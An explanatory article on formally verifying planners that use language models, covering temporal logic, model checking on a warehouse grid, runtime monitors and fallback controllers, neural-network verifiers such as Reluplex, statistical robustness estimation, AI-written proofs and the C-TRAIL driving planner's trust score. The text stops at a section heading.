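# Formal Safety Verification of Planners That Use Language Models

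## Planners, language models and what a safety guarantee says

Formal safety verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system never does something its designers have specified as unsafe. Computer scientists developed the main techniques from the 1970s onwards, for programs and circuits. A planner is the part of an autonomous system that chooses a sequence of actions, or a path, towards a goal. Since about 2022, builders of robots, cars, drones and software agents have increasingly used a language model, a large neural network trained on text, to make some of these choices. Such planners are hard to verify because a proof needs an exact statement of correct behaviour, and nobody has one for a language model. Most work therefore tries to prove something about what surrounds the model: the plan it writes, the next action before the robot carries it out, or the simpler controller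 that takes over when a plan is no good.

### From sensors to motors

A robot or a self-driving car runs a chain of components that engineers call a stack. Cameras, laser scanners and wheel sensors deliver raw measurements. Perception software, now mostly neural networks, turns the measurements into objects with positions and speeds, and a world model stores those objects together with assumptions about how they move. The planner uses the world model to decide what to do, and controllers convert the decision into steering angles and motor currents. Something can go wrong wherever one component passes information to the next. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that information about uncertainty can get lost at each of these boundaries, so a strong benchmark score for one component does not establish that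 the whole system behaves correctly.

Planning usually happens on two levels. A high-level planner breaks "make a salad" into sub-tasks such as taking the lettuce out of the fridge, and a motion planner turns each sub-task into a trajectory for the robot arm. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) uses this split in its experiments. A language model picks the steps, and the motion planner rejects any trajectory on which the arm would hit something. This check is useful, but it only covers collisions, so it would not stop the arm from setting a can of solvent on a hotplate if the path were clear.

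A software agent has a shorter stack. Text and database records replace sensor readings, and tool calls, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, replace motor commands.

The language model normally works at the high level, where designers give it one of four jobs. The simplest is to propose actions. The prompt describes the task and the scene, and the model returns a list of steps.

A language model can also rank options. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, starts from a fixed list of skills. The language model scores how well each skill suits the instruction, and the system multiplies that score by an estimate of whether the skill can succeed now. Suppose "pick up the box" scores 0.8 for suitability but only 0.1 for feasibility, because the box is across the room. Its product is 0.08, so it ranks below "drive to the box", which scores 0.5 and 0.9 for a product of 0.45. The multiplication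 moves infeasible actions down the list but doesn't rule them out, and Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, that it carries no formal guarantee.

In other systems, the language model writes the whole plan as a program, with loops and conditions that a flat list of steps cannot express. People can inspect and reuse such code, an advantage that the review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) credits to the Code-as-Policies system.

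The language model's remaining job is to translate the user's instruction into a formal goal, for instance in PDDL, the standard input language of AI planners, in which each action has preconditions and effects. A conventional planner then searches for a plan, which satisfies the formal goal by construction. This makes it easy to verify the plan against the formal goal, but the formal goal may differ from what the user meant, and checking that is as hard as ever.

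Wang and colleagues report that most of these systems request a new plan either after every action or when an action fails. A proof about one plan therefore no longer applies once the planner replaces that plan.

In *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, Mendez-Mendez (2025) built 16 algorithms in which a language model replaced parts of a conventional robot planner, and ran 13,750 evaluations in three domains. The planners with a language model succeeded less often and took longer than the engineered ones. The study tested the models of 2025 on problems that a conventional planner could already express. The attraction of a language model is in handling instructions that nobody foresaw when programming the robot.

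### A robot, a person and twelve cells

A small example is enough to explain most of the definitions. A warehouse floor has twelve cells, in columns A to D and rows 1 to 3. A robot starts in A1 and has to bring a box to D1. A person stands in C1. At each time step, the robot moves to a neighbouring cell, never diagonally, or waits. It must never enter a cell that holds a person.

A state describes everything relevant at one instant. Here, the robot's cell and the person's cell are enough, so there are 12 × 12 = 144 possible states. An action is one thing the robot can do in a state, such as moving north or waiting. A run is the sequence of states that results as time passes. One plan can lead to many runs because the person also moves. The specification is the precise statement of what every run must satisfy.

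The rule about the person is a safety property, a class that *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines formally. The paper treats a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A property P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a point i such that any run consisting of the first i states of σ followed by a continuation β is also outside P. Once the robot has driven into the person's cell, nothing it does later can undo the violation, and an observer can identify the tick at which it happened. "The robot eventually delivers the box" is a liveness property. No finite stretch of behaviour can refute it, because the robot might still deliver the box later. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline to the delivery requirement makes it a safety property, because a robot that has not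 delivered the box within ten ticks has violated "delivers within ten ticks" whatever it does next.

A guarantee of safety alone does not establish how much work a robot will get done, since a robot that never moves also satisfies the rule about the person. Dantas and colleagues therefore favour a measure that counts only tasks completed both correctly and within the specification.

Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "not" and "if". G means "always" (globally), F means "eventually", X means "at the next instant", and "φ U ψ" means that φ holds until ψ does, and that ψ does come. For the warehouse, with one copy of the rule for each cell c:

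- G(enter(c) → ¬person(c)): always, if the robot enters cell c, there is no person in c at that instant.
- F delivered: at some point the box is in D1.
- G(order → F delivered): always, if an order comes in, a delivery follows.

The same patterns apply to software. Dantas and colleagues give the example G(¬auth → ¬access), which forbids access to data in any state where the agent has not authenticated.

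The original logic, LTL, describes infinite runs. Plans end, so work on planners mostly uses LTLf, the version for finite runs. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, shows that the two share a syntax but that some formulas change meaning. On an infinite run, GF charging means that the robot returns to its charger again and again, but on a finite run it means only that the robot is charging at the last instant. In LTLf, "next" also requires that a next instant exists, so a plan that ends with a tool call violates the rule "after every tool call, verify the output at the next step".

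The direct plan goes A1, B1, C1, D1, and the detour goes A1, A2, B2, C2, D2, D1. If the person stays in C1, the direct plan breaks the rule at tick 2, when the robot enters C1. The detour satisfies the rule at all six instants and also delivers the box.

### Ways of checking a plan

Two runs are easy to check by hand, but real systems have far more. The methods differ in when they check. Some check before the robot acts, which requires the complete plan. Others check each step as the robot acts, or check afterwards for an audit. Of the studies that Dantas and colleagues surveyed, 15 check before execution, eight during it and six after.

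Model checking is an exhaustive automatic search of a system model for a run that violates the specification. The model consists of the states, the possible starting states, the transitions between states, and labels for which basic facts hold in each state. The tool negates the specification, turns the negation into a small machine that recognises bad runs, and searches for a run that both the system and this machine allow. If it finds one, it gives the designers that run as a counterexample. Suppose the person in the warehouse can now stay or move one cell per tick. The person has 1,063 possible walks over the five ticks of the detour, but walks that reach the same cell at the same tick have the same future, so the search can merge them and check at most 48 combinations of tick and cell. The detour, which passed when the person stood still, now fails because the person can walk from C1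 to C2 to B2 and arrive in B2 together with the robot at tick 2. Merging keeps small problems manageable, but the number of states still grows rapidly with longer plans and richer descriptions. The verified systems in the survey by Dantas and colleagues handled plans of 5 to 30 actions.

For things that move continuously, such as cars, engineers work with reachable sets. Althoff, Frehse and Girard, in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define the task as computing every state that a system can reach from all its initial states and for all admissible inputs and parameters. A trajectory that is safe when the car follows it perfectly may be unsafe when the car deviates slightly, so Althoff and Dolan, in *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, include disturbances and sensor noise. The exact set is easy to write down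 on the grid, but for continuous systems it is often too hard to compute, so tools compute a larger set that certainly contains it. If the larger set avoids the hazard, so does the exact one, but some harmless plans fail the check.

| Tick | Cells the person could be in | Detour | Direct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C1 | A1 | A1 |
| 1 | B1, C1, C2, D1 | A2 | B1 |
| 2 | the cells of tick 1 and A1, B2, C3, D2 | B2 | C1 |
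| 3 | every cell except A3 | C2 | D1 |
| 4 | all twelve | D2 | – |
| 5 | all twelve | D1 | – |

After four ticks the person could be anywhere, so no plan that still has the robot moving at tick 4 can pass. No plan that reaches D1 before tick 4 can pass either. But the short plan "go to A2, then wait" passes, because the person cannot be in A2 at tick 1 and a waiting robot does not enter a new location. The usual solution is to prove safety for a short plan that ends with the robot stopped, then look again and extend the plan.

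The wording of the rule matters because a rule against ever sharing a cell would be impossible to guarantee, since the person may still walk into the waiting robot. Althoff, an engineer at the Technical University of Munich, limits his guarantee for cars in the same way. He guarantees only that the car does not cause a collision, because a car stuck in a traffic jam cannot avoid being hit from behind.

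A runtime monitor is a program that watches the running system and reports or blocks a step that would violate the specification. It checks only the language model's output, not its internal workings. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) recommends this division of labour for autonomous systems. Suppose the language model has produced the direct plan and the person stands still. Before each move, the monitor compares the next cell with the person's detected position. B1 is free, so the monitor lets the robot move there. The person is in C1, the next cell, so the monitor blocks that move. If the person can walk, this monitor is too weak, because it would let the robot into B1 in the same tick that the person steps there. A stricter monitor blocks moves into any cell that the person could reach within one tick, so it would stop the direct plan at its first move.

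When a monitor checks an action, it cannot always take later actions into account, because the planner may not have generated them yet. In the warehouse this does no harm, because waiting is always possible and allowed. But a loaded forklift that needs several metres to brake could pass every one-step check and still reach a state where every remaining option leads to an unsafe outcome.

A fallback controller is a simpler, separately verified controller that takes over when the planner's proposal is rejected or late. Zheng and colleagues build on a design named Simplex, in which a capable learned controller normally runs the system, a monitor checks it, and a switch transfers control to a verified safe controller when trouble appears. For the warehouse robot, the fallback is to stop. If the robot rolls on by one cell before it stands still, the monitor has to confirm in advance that both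 the next cell and the one it would roll into are safe. The move from A1 to A2 passes this test, since the robot would roll into A3 at tick 2 and the person needs four ticks to get there. A fallback works only if the switch happens while the simpler controller can still keep the system safe.

### What kind of claim, and on what conditions

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of different strengths. The strongest is a proof under stated assumptions. It might show that, for every starting position and every path a person could walk at up to one cell per tick, the robot never enters an occupied cell, however long it runs. A proof up to a bound covers only, for example, every run of at most 20 ticks, or every floor of up to twelve cells with one person on it. It is just as exhaustive within the bound, but a proof for 20 ticks doesn't show that the robot is safe at tick 21.

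A probability bound gives a ceiling on how often violations occur. Suppose the robot completes 299 independent runs without a violation. If the true violation rate were 1% or more, the chance of this would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. The engineers may then claim a rate below 1% at 95% confidence, provided that future runs come from the same conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that drives a million miles without intervention, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and 95% confidence would take roughly three million failure-free miles. The paper also warns that human drivers may grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them,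 in which case the earlier miles would no longer represent current driving conditions.

A plain test result is the weakest of the four because it covers only the cases someone tried. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI and its testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

The ranking holds only when the assumptions are equally good. A proof about a badly wrong model of the warehouse may be worth less than 299 runs on the real floor. Every proof in this field has the form "if the model of the world and the specification are right, then the system is safe". Dalrymple and colleagues make this explicit by splitting a guarantee into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that certifies the system against both. The warehouse proof's world model has one person who covers at most one cell per tick,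 so the proof no longer applies if there is a second person or if the person runs. Its specification also misses one kind of collision. If the robot moves from B1 to C1 while the person moves from C1 to B1, the two collide on the way but never occupy the same cell at the same tick, so G(enter(c) → ¬person(c)) holds throughout and a model checker would pass the run.

A language model in the stack adds difficulties of its own and makes some older ones worse:

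- Nobody can write down what the correct output of the network would be for every prompt, so a prover has nothing definite to prove, quite apart from the network's size.
- Instructions and camera images come from an open-ended space, and neither a test suite nor a set of simple mathematical bounds captures everything that users and streets will produce.
- Translation of rules into logic goes wrong without any visible sign: in one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, the older model GPT-4o wrote PDDL that was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases and faithful to the meaning in 24.8%.
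- Formal methods typically assume a complete and accurate model of the surroundings, as Ferrando notes, while streets and warehouses keep producing things that the model leaves out.
- Perception is uncertain, and a proof that starts from "the person is in C1" inherits every error of the detector that put the person there.
- A language model may take longer to answer than a moving vehicle can wait.
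- Providers update their models frequently, and evidence about one version need not hold for the next.

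## Proving properties of the neural network itself: from aircraft collision avoidance to language models

A trained neural network is a fixed numerical function, so in principle we can prove properties of it. Verifying a network N means showing that, for every input x in a region X, the output N(x) lies in a safe set Y. Most tools search for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If the search rules out every candidate, the property holds for all of X, including the infinitely many inputs that nobody tested. In 2017 this worked for small networks that help aircraft avoid each other. Nobody has done it for a modern language model, and faster computers alone would not make it possible.

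### Bounds worked out by hand

The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and applies an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

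Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons a and b, and one output y:

- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, −x)
- y = 2a + 2b − 1

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the safety rule requires that y never exceeds 2. One of a and b is always zero, so a + b equals the absolute value of x. This keeps y between −1 and 1, so the rule holds. Interval propagation cannot show this because it does not account for a and b depending on the same x. It bounds each of them between 0 and 1, and therefore bounds y between −1 and 3. For y to reach 3, a and b would both have to be 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

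The slack grows with depth. If y is fed into an identical group of three neurons, whose output is fed into another, and so on, the true range stays the same, but each group doubles the slack from the previous one and adds more.

| Groups in a row | True range of the output | Range from interval propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 3 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 7 |
| 3 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 15 |
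| 10 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 2,047 |

One remedy is to split the problem by the sign of x. If x is negative or zero, a is 0, and if x is positive, b is 0. In each case interval propagation gives the exact upper bound of 1. But ten groups in a row, with two cases each, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

Another remedy is for the verifier to bound each value with a linear formula in x instead of a fixed range. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so a + b is at most 1, and so is y. The verifier doesn't need to split cases. In real networks the terms rarely cancel this completely, so the strongest tools combine linear bounds with case splits.

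### The aircraft networks of 2017

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 neural networks to approximate a large lookup table of advisories. Each network had five inputs, describing things such as the speed and course of the two aircraft, and 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five outputs were scores for advisories such as "clear of conflict" or "strong right", and the system chose the advisory with the lowest score. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks without simplifying them.

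Researchers could express the properties they wanted from the collision avoidance network in numbers. For example, the rule that a nearby aircraft coming from the left must trigger the advisory "strong right" translates into limits on the network's inputs and a comparison between its output scores.

The obstacle was the number of cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU relation before correcting the violations one by one. It splits the problem into two cases only after correcting the same neuron five times. Katz and colleagues often found that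 after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the tightened bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

As a first trial they posed eight simple questions with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers managed three. The properties that mattered for flight took much longer:

| Property | Networks | Result | Solving time |
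|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | about 110 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours in total |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | timeout |
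| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had already shown up in simulations, and the team planned to retrain that network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the team decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. In this case the specification needed correcting rather than the networks, even though it involved only five input numbers and five advisory scores.

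Verification time also depends on the size of the input region. For one test input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 leave the advisory the same, and about four hours to prove it for changes of up to 0.1.

These proofs concern the advisories and do not establish that an aircraft following them avoids a collision. That also depends on how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that connection to later work. Their tool also calculated with rounded numbers. It regularly checked the accumulated rounding error, but they listed a stricter guarantee of soundness as future work.

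Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, the puzzle of choosing true or false for many variables so that every clause, such as "p or q or not r", is true. A few neurons can compute whether a clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − (1 − r)) is 1 when the example clause is true and 0 when it is false. A network that adds up these values for all the clauses outputs the number of clauses only if the input solves the puzzle. The complete proof needs extra neurons to handle inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time, which no known method does. Verification can still be manageable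 in particular cases, as it was for the aircraft networks.

### Larger networks and small transformers

Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly contest that runs the tools on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, because a verifier that wrongly declares a network safe is worse than one that gives up. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. The contest still includes the ACAS Xu networks, which are now among the smaller entries.

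| Network in the 2025 contest | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

The organisers set problems of these sizes, but a tool can enter a category and still run out of time on many of its questions. The parameter count also overstates how far verification has come. The largest image generator has 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and some VGG16 questions allow only one pixel to change. For the larger networks, the developers of NNV, one of the competing tools, added a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

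The vision transformers are the entries most relevant to language models, which are also transformers. They are deliberately shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads each, and they use a different component in place of the standard layer normalisation. The two models classify 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly. The task is to prove, within 100 seconds per image, that the classification stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255.

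Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because of attention, the operation that weighs each part of the input against the others. Attention multiplies values that all depend on the input, and it uses softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions using exponentials. A verifier can describe a ReLU exactly with two cases because it consists of two straight pieces, but softmax is curved everywhere, so the verifier has to enclose it between simpler functions, which gives looser bounds. Much current work tries to tighten these bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises over the softmax exactly, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) refines a coarse approximation step by step, and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) works on the attention operation.

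A language model with ten billion parameters, modest by 2026 standards, is more than 130,000 times as large as the larger of the two vision transformers. It also has many more layers, and the toy network above shows that loose bounds can become looser with depth.

### The missing formula

Even if a future tool could handle a model of any size, its users would still have to specify the property to prove. The aircraft networks receive distances, angles and speeds as numbers, so limits on those numbers make a meaningful specification. A language model receives and produces tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and nobody has a formula over tokens that is true exactly when the text describes a safe plan. "Put the can on the hotplate" is harmless if the can holds soup and dangerous if it holds solvent, and the same plan can be worded in thousands of ways. Zheng and colleagues point out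 that safety requirements are about objects, their positions and how they change over time. Neither pixels nor a network's internal features correspond to these in a way that a prover could use.

An exact formula would also make much of the proof unnecessary. A program that decides whether a text describes a safe plan could check every plan as it arrives and discard the unsafe ones, whichever model wrote them. A proof about the model would still be of some use, because it would show in advance that the robot never has to stop for lack of an acceptable plan.

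Without such a formula, much of the research on transformers has focused on robustness, the property that small changes to the input leave the output unchanged. Robustness is popular because specifying it takes only a reference input and a distance, with no description of correct behaviour. For the same reason, it is a poor substitute for plan safety. A warehouse planner that always answers "drive through C1" is perfectly robust, but its plan is unsafe when a person is standing in C1. A good planner must also react to some very small changes. Changing "the person is in C1" to "the person is in C2" alters one character of the prompt but may change which route is safe.

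The way language models produce text adds another difficulty. The network computes a probability for every possible next token. The system then usually draws one at random, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A proof about a complete plan would have to cover every branch, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Given only a safe token with a score of 10 and an unsafe one with a score of 0, the unsafe one comes up about 45 times in a million draws. Unless the system cuts off unlikely tokens or always takes the most likely one, "the model never proposes this action" is false, and only a statement about probabilities can be true. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) accordingly applies bounded checking with PCTL, a temporal logic that includes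 probabilities.

Even a successful proof would apply only to one set of weights. A customer who uses the model through a provider's interface often has no access to the weights and could not repeat the proof after an update. This is a strong practical reason to prefer guarantees that do not depend on the weights, such as those some robot shields provide, because they still hold when the model changes.

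Some theorists are looking for another way to avoid analyzing the weights directly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes to relate transformers to automata, simple abstract machines whose abilities mathematicians understand well. The results would explain what a given architecture can and cannot compute, which could rule out some uses of a model. However, a model that can compute a safe route may still output an unsafe one.

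### Counting failures instead of excluding them

When engineers cannot prove that a network is robust, they can estimate how often small changes to an input alter its answer. In *Towards Robust LLMs* (2025), Levy, Ashrov and Guy Katz, who led the Reluplex work, adapt RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) to language models. RoMA estimates the proportion of small changes to an input that leave the classification the same, whereas a formal verifier checks whether any such change can alter it.

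RoMA needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It takes a sentence and produces up to 1,000 variants by replacing randomly chosen words with words of similar meaning. It runs the model on each variant and records the confidence of the runner-up class, which shows how close the model came to giving a different answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or do so after a standard transformation, RoMA can use that distribution to calculate how often the answer would change.

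Levy and colleagues applied this to two versions of BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, which they used to classify sentences as positive or negative. The average robustness was 97.18% for one version and 96.60% for the other. Robustness to typing errors was lower. The scores for typos were not normally distributed even after the transformation, so the statistical argument did not apply, but there were few enough possible typos to test them all. The exact results were 94.61% and 93.84%, close to the sampled estimates of 94.44% and 93.94%.

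On the six small artificial networks where Exact Count, a formal method, finished calculating the true proportion, RoMA's estimate differed from it by at most one percentage point. On five ACAS Xu networks, Exact Count had no answer after 24 hours, while RoMA needed less than 16 minutes for each.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for AI regulation, overstates the significance of this agreement by treating it as confirmation that statistical methods can deliver the assurance that critical systems need. The comparison covers networks that are tiny even by 2017 standards, and nobody knows the true value for BERT under word replacement. An error of one percentage point also matters a great deal when the acceptable failure rate is far below 1%.

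The more serious limitation is that RoMA assumes random changes, which suits a scratched lens or a noisy radio link but not an attacker. At a robustness of 97.18%, about 28 of 1,000 reworded sentences get a different classification on average, and an attacker who can try different wordings needs only one of them. The test also covers only a choice between two labels, which is much simpler than producing a twenty-step plan.

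*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2026), by the same team, examines RoMA as a monitor for models in operation. In the BERT experiment with similar words, checking all 1,821 sentences took under 36 minutes, or little more than a second per sentence. A household robot could wait that long before starting a task, but a car in traffic could not. With a much larger model, 1,000 extra runs for every decision would also require a lot of computation.

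### Why ordinary code is easier

Researchers have made little progress in proving properties of language models, but the models have quickly become better at writing proofs. Proving security properties of compiled code used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which the language model Claude proved such properties for 123 open-source libraries.

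The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs random data to make them crash. The team turned these tests into formal specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 entry points and, unlike fuzz tests, every input under 64 megabytes, and they hold for a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled Linux. Each theorem establishes that the program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error, but not that it computes the right result.

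Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs in total (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The proof for a single program of 18,000 machine instructions runs to about 600,000 lines (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). While writing the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

In *AlphaProof Code*, published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved a more demanding kind of property, namely central security properties of the Signal messenger's encryption library at the level of machine code. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

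Nobody has to read all those lines of proof. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that a language model can invent nonsense while writing a proof without doing harm, because a small, separately verified checker rejects every invalid step and the model has to try again. People still have to read the specification and the model of the processor, since the checker only confirms that the proof establishes the stated theorem. In the Signal project, the specification and processor model came to about 26,000 lines, one for every 250 lines of proof. For AI-written Lean code in general, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from mathematicians who use Lean, recommends tests before readers rely on the label "checked".

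Ordinary code suits formal proof because its parts have a purpose. A programmer writes one function to read a file header and another to copy a block of memory, so a prover can establish a small fact about each and combine the facts. The processor's manual defines what every instruction does, so a property such as "never writes outside its own memory" has an exact meaning. Training leaves no such structure in a network. Nobody wrote the individual weights for a reason, and no manual lists what each one contributes.

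The program that runs a language model is ordinary code, mostly for multiplying large tables of numbers. Someone could prove that it never crashes, but that proof would hold for any weights, so we could learn nothing from it about the plans the model produces.

For a planner, the useful targets for proof are therefore the runtime monitor and the fallback controller. For the stricter of the two warehouse monitors, the theorem would state that, for every position of robot and person and every text from the planner, the monitor passes on a move only if the person cannot reach the target cell within one tick. "Every text" includes nonsense, malicious instructions and the output of future models, so the proof does not depend on how the text was produced. For the fallback, the theorem would state that the braking routine always stops the robot within one cell, given a model of the motors and the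 floor. Having machines write the proofs makes both theorems easier to establish, but it does not correct the detector's errors.

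## Checks without proof: the C-TRAIL driving planner and the LEASH robot gates

Many builders of language-model planners filter the model's output with a score or a second learned model instead of using a proved monitor or fallback, then measure how much the results improve. Two systems from 2026 take this approach. C-TRAIL plans routes for cars, and LEASH checks the actions of robot arms. Both made their planners safer or more accurate in tests, but neither comes with a proof that future runs will be safe.

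### How C-TRAIL turns agreement into trust

*C-TRAIL* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for its knowledge of traffic. The model sometimes gets the scene wrong, so the planner uses a trust score to set how much influence the model's advice has. The planner cycles through three steps called recall, plan and update.

In the recall step, a program writes the position, speed, acceleration, heading and lane of the car and its neighbours into a prompt. The language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then places each neighbour in one of eight relations to the car, such as "ahead" or "right ahead", and recommends one of five actions: carry on, speed up, slow down, turn left or turn right. The program sends the same prompt five times, and random sampling can make the answers differ.

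For each neighbour, C-TRAIL computes an agreement score:

agreement = max pₖ − 0.3 · H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the five answers that gave relation k. H is the entropy, which is zero when all answers are the same and grows as they scatter. With natural logarithms, the possible scores include these:

| Five answers | Largest share | Entropy | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
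| All the same | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Four to one | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Three to two | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| All different | 0.2 | 1.61 | −0.28 |

Researchers call this use of repeated answers self-consistency. C-TRAIL averages the score over all neighbours, so one confusing vehicle hardly lowers the result. If nine neighbours score 1 and the tenth scores −0.28, the average is still 0.87.

A feasibility score then compares the state that the recommended action should produce with the state the sensors observe. It gives equal weight to the differences in speed, acceleration and heading and to whether the lane matches. The two scores combine as follows:

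C = agreement × σ(κ · (feasibility − η))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The agreement score counts almost fully far above the threshold η, is halved at the threshold, and hardly counts far below it. This gate therefore reduces the weight of bad advice but does not forbid an action. The paper gives no values for η or the steepness κ, so it is unclear how strict the gate was in the experiments.

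The plan step uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out sequences of actions in a simulation and spends more attempts on the promising ones. C-TRAIL simulates 50 drives per decision. At each point it tries the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + C · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of action a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N is the number of visits to that point. π(a) is a random prior that favours what the language model recommended. If the model recommends turning right in all five answers, that action gets 73% of the prior on average. C multiplies the prior, so the model's advice steers the search if it is trusted but has little effect otherwise. The car takes the action that the search tried most often.

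In the update step, C-TRAIL then recomputes the scores from the vehicles' new positions. A bad outcome, such as a collision, moves the trust in the language model towards a neutral 0.5.

### Five wrong answers with a perfect score

The paper's sample prompt describes a car travelling at 24.0 metres per second. Another vehicle is 14.6 metres ahead in the lane to its right, travelling at 17.3 metres per second, so the correct relation is "right ahead". Suppose the language model answers "left ahead" all five times and recommends turning right. The most common answer then has a share of 1, the entropy is 0, and the agreement score is 1. Four correct answers and one wrong one would have scored 0.65, so the unanimous mistake is treated as more trustworthy than a nearly unanimous correct answer.

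The feasibility score does not help, because the car is physically able to turn right and none of the four terms includes the distance to another vehicle. After the lane change, the car would close the gap in about two seconds. The tree search may still prevent the collision despite the trust score, since simulated drives that turn right would go badly and lower Q.

Studies on other tasks suggest that such agreement on wrong answers is common. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. This figure does not apply to traffic scenes, because the questions were hard and GPT-4.1 is an old model, though C-TRAIL's GPT-4o is no newer.

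Models that reason before answering make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on five benchmarks, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the rate rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right, by a factor of 2.7 on average. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated across all samples stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow.

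### What the driving experiments measured

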